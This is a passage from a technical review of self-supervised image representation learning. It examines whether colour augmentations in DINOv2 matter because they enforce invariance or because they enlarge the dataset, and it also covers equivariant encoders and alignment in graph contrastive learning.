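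They trained ViT-L, a large Vision Transformer, on three datasets and fitted linear probes on ImageNet. Shared was 1.3 points behind Original after training on ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images), 1.0 point behind with ImageNet-22k (about 14 million), and 0.4 points behind with LVD-142M (142 million). Crop + Resize and Crop were much further behind on the smallest dataset, but only about a point behind on the largest.

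The table gives probe accuracy after training on LVD-142M, with and without the masked-patch loss. iNaturalist is a collection of photographs of plant and animal species.

| Configuration | ImageNet, with masking | ImageNet, without | iNaturalist, with masking | iNaturalist, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | 84.0% | 73.6% | 74.7% |
| Shared | 84.0% | 82.6% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| Crop + Resize | 83.5% | 82.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% |
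| Crop | 83.4% | 82.1% | 71.4% | 69.8% |

Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that enforced invariance is useful but unnecessary, that it matters less as training is scaled up, and that augmentations help mainly by enlarging the dataset. The absolute accuracies strongly support the first conclusion. An encoder trained on ImageNet-22k with only plain crops and masking reached 84.0% on ImageNet, compared with 79.3% for I-JEPA, the best competing method without colour alterations.

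The split between the two roles is less clear than the paper's summary suggests, because even with 142 million images it depends on the test and on the other loss in use. On ImageNet without masking, Shared and Crop + Resize have the same accuracy, so the extra tinted images contributed nothing and the whole 1.4-point advantage came from requiring invariance. On iNaturalist, the extra images added 2.8 points and requiring invariance added 0.6.

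Colour invariance can also reduce accuracy. Moutakanni and colleagues tested the encoders trained on ImageNet-22k on ten tasks not used to tune DINOv2, including satellite images, chest X-rays, logos and shop products. Crop beat Original on eight. On traffic signs, Crop reached 85.1% and Original 80.3%, but Crop + Resize, which also leaves colours unchanged, reached only 76.3%. Colour alone cannot explain that result, and the random zoom may matter more for signs.

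### What invariance remains

Moutakanni and colleagues made 16 augmented views of each of 100 images and measured the average cosine similarity between views of the same image. It was 0.69 for the Original encoder, 0.64 for Shared, 0.58 for Crop + Resize and 0.56 for Crop, so most of the similarity remained even when training did not enforce colour invariance. The experiment therefore shows that training does not have to enforce this invariance. It does not show whether a good encoder can do without it, because the data and the architecture seem to supply some of it.

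Cropping also still defines pairs of views. In the Crop configuration, a large window covers 77% of the scaled image and a small one 15%. The student receives a small window, perhaps showing only a dog's ear, and is trained to match the teacher's output for a window that contains most of the dog. This requires strong invariance to position and missing context. Masking imposes a similar requirement within a view. Two large windows always share at least 73% of their area, so matching them requires little invariance. Removing every hand-designed colour alteration reduces the role of view-invariance but does not eliminate it.

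The absence of negatives in DINOv2 also limits the result. If SimCLR used the Shared configuration, each image in the batch would have its own random tint, shared by all its views. The tint would help the encoder match views of the same image, much like the random integer that Chen, Luo and Li used to suppress the features of photographs, so learning it would lower the InfoNCE loss. Moutakanni and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to other methods, but they tested only DINOv2, so their result does not show how much of SimCLR's success comes from enforced invariance.

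### What an ablation can show about cause

An ablation that removes an augmentation measures the combined effect of several changes. The removal alters which differences the encoder must ignore and how many distinct images it sees. It may also let the encoder use a shortcut, make the task easier or harder to optimise, and change the best learning rate.

DINOv2 provides an example of the last problem. Moutakanni and colleagues had two sets of training settings, one tuned for long runs on large datasets and one for short runs on ImageNet-1k. With the long-run settings, changing from Original to Crop + Resize on ImageNet-1k lowered accuracy by 29.1 points, to 49.6%. The drop is about as large as SimCLR's, and on its own it would have seemed to confirm the belief that these methods depend on colour alterations. Changing only the learning rate raised accuracy to 74.2%, and using all the short-run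 settings raised it to 78.7%.

Removing an augmentation is more informative when accuracy holds up than when it collapses. If accuracy holds up, the augmentation was unnecessary in that setting, whatever else changed. If accuracy collapses, the cause may be the missing invariance, the smaller effective dataset or a learning rate that suits the old task. SimCLR's 27.6-point drop in accuracy with crops alone is ambiguous in this way, although the colour shortcut is an independent reason to expect a large drop.

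The runs on ImageNet-1k lasted 125,000 steps, while those on the larger datasets lasted 625,000 steps and used the other settings. The shrinking gap between Shared and Original thus reflects more data, longer training and different tuning together. With batches of two to three thousand images, each ImageNet-1k image appears at least 200 times in the short run, but each LVD-142M image appears only about ten times in the long run. Extra versions of an image matter less if the image is seldom repeated. By contrast, the gap between Original and the best configuration without colour alterations grew with model size, from 0.6 points for the two smaller Transformers to 1.1 for ViT-L and 1.5 for ViT-H.

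Fully separating the two roles would require a fourth combination: training for invariance without multiplying the images. An experimenter could give each photograph a fixed pair of differently coloured versions and reuse that pair throughout training. Without this case, we cannot tell from the comparison whether training for invariance helps only when the network also sees many versions of each image.

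### Newer encoders and ablations

Large encoders still use the old augmentations. According to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), the largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion weights, and its dataset, LVD-1689M, comes from about 17 billion Instagram images. *DINOv3* attributes the progress to larger datasets and models, along with careful preparation and optimisation. Yet according to *Growing to See* (2026), the public DINOv3 recipe for ImageNet still uses two large and eight small crops per image, with colour changes, greyscale conversion, blur and solarisation. The results of Moutakanni and colleagues would support this choice for a ViT-L trained on 1.3 million images.

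*Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the number of unique images from the effect of repeating them during training. The paper trained iBOT, which combines self-distillation with masked-patch prediction, on satellite images. At 200 million presentations, a random 1.5% of the pool (0.75 million images) gave an average nearest-neighbour accuracy of 92.24% over six tasks, while the full pool of 51 million gave 89.12%. But on ImageNet, halving the pool lowered accuracy by more than four points. More unique images can help, hurt or make little difference, depending on the collection, which complicates the idea that augmentation helps because it enlarges the dataset.

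Barseghyan and colleagues then removed the colour changes, greyscale conversion, blur and solarisation for the small satellite subset and kept cropping, mirroring and masking. This lowered accuracy after 100 million image presentations from 92.51% to 89.10%. With only the remaining augmentations, accuracy still rose from 84.00% after 10 million presentations to 89.69% after 400 million, when each image had been shown more than 500 times. Moutakanni and colleagues had found that longer training without colour changes made the encoder worse on ImageNet-1k, so such training is not always harmful. Barseghyan and colleagues note that cropping and masking still vary the images, so their runs cannot establish whether repetition helps independently of augmentation. Each result also comes from a single training run.

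*Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that more data can always replace augmentation. It analyses linear models on inputs with noisy, irrelevant features, and measures how well the augmentation matches that noise. A model trained with labels learns to ignore the noise if the match is good or the sample is large enough. A self-supervised model needs the match to exceed a minimum however much data there is, because without labels, only the augmentation can identify the irrelevant features. This need not contradict the DINOv2 experiments, since crops and masks may already disturb enough of what is irrelevant in photographs.

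### Encoders that keep track of the augmentation

If a later task needs colour or position, an alternative to removing the augmentation is to let the representation register it. An encoder $f$ is equivariant to an alteration $T$ if the representation changes in a predictable way,

$$f(Tx) = M_T\, f(x),$$

where $M_T$ depends on the alteration and not on the image. Rotating a photograph might, for example, turn two of the outputs through the same angle while the others stay fixed. A fully invariant encoder satisfies the equation trivially, with $M_T$ the identity, so a method that aims for equivariance needs some means of ruling that solution out.

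Several methods train the network to keep information about the augmentations. AugSelf adds a task to SimCLR in which the network predicts the augmentation settings from the two views. EquiMod trains a module to predict how the representation moves when the settings change. *EquiCaps* (2025) compares such methods by fitting simple predictors on frozen encoders, one for the object's class and others for its rotation, its position and the colour of the floor and the spotlight. Xiao and colleagues (2020) give each augmentation its own subspace, so that the colour subspace, for example, must be invariant to every augmentation except colour. They also include a subspace that is invariant to all the augmentations.

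Invariance and equivariance can also be encouraged at different layers of the network. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) adds an equivariance penalty at one layer of MoCo-v3, DINO or Barlow Twins and keeps the usual invariance loss at another. The penalty covers only geometric transformations that can be undone. This excludes random cropping, which discards part of the image, so no matrix could recover the full image's representation from the crop's. Separating the layers in the same way improved earlier methods that combined invariance and equivariance.

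The invariant and equivariant tasks are related. For example, recognising an object (invariant) helps to infer which side of it the light falls on (equivariant). *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) therefore trains some components for both tasks and others for only one, and reports better transfer to later tasks than with two independent output heads. *SEIS* (2026) found that invariance and equivariance can increase together. Adding shifted, rotated and stretched images to supervised training raised a network's invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41 and its equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62. The two properties can lie in different directions of the representation, and a linear probe can use whichever direction is relevant to its task.

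*Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) found that DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo were worse at predicting rotations than MAE and I-JEPA, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. MAE and I-JEPA are weaker on tasks that call for invariance. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the MAE and I-JEPA models were much larger and some were trained on more data. Training iBOT and DINOv2 to also reconstruct altered images, with the network and data unchanged, brought small but consistent gains.

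Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues measured how much an encoder could gain from information about exactly what changed between views. Using pairs of face photographs, they gave their method the attributes that differed between the two images. The probe's F1 score for the attributes was then 0.68 whether augmentation was weak or strong, compared with 0.55 and 0.58 for ordinary InfoNCE on such pairs. This is an upper limit, since the method uses labels that a real application would lack.

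### Imperfect alignment in graph data

Experiments on graphs, such as networks of scientific papers linked by citations, suggest that full invariance can hurt contrastive learning. The usual augmentation deletes some links and node features. *Perfect Alignment May be Poisonous to Graph Contrastive Learning* tested progressively higher deletion rates. As the rate increased, nodes sometimes became less similar to the centre of their own class, but their similarity to the centres of other classes fell much faster, and accuracy rose. Past a certain rate, accuracy dropped sharply because the altered graph no longer determined the label. The gains came more from pushing classes apart than from gathering each class together.

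The accompanying theorem concerns the average similarity between a node and the centre of another class, for representations of length 1. It is at least

$$1 - \tfrac13\delta^2 - \tfrac23\,\delta\,\delta_- - \tfrac12\,\delta_-^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the typical distance between a node's representation and that of its altered copy, and $\delta_-$ the typical distance between nodes of different classes. With $\delta_- = 1$, this floor drops from 0.35 at $\delta = 0.2$ to 0.08 at $\delta = 0.5$. Looser alignment thus permits classes to be further apart. It does not force them apart, because the similarity may stay well above the floor. A second theorem, on the classification loss, has the same form, with a lower limit that falls as alignment loosens.

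The claim that perfect alignment is harmful therefore rests on the experiments. But raising the deletion rate not only changes alignment but also produces more varied altered graphs and makes partners harder to match, so these experiments have the same confounds as the image ablations. A cleaner test would fix the deletion rate and vary only the weight that the loss gives to alignment.
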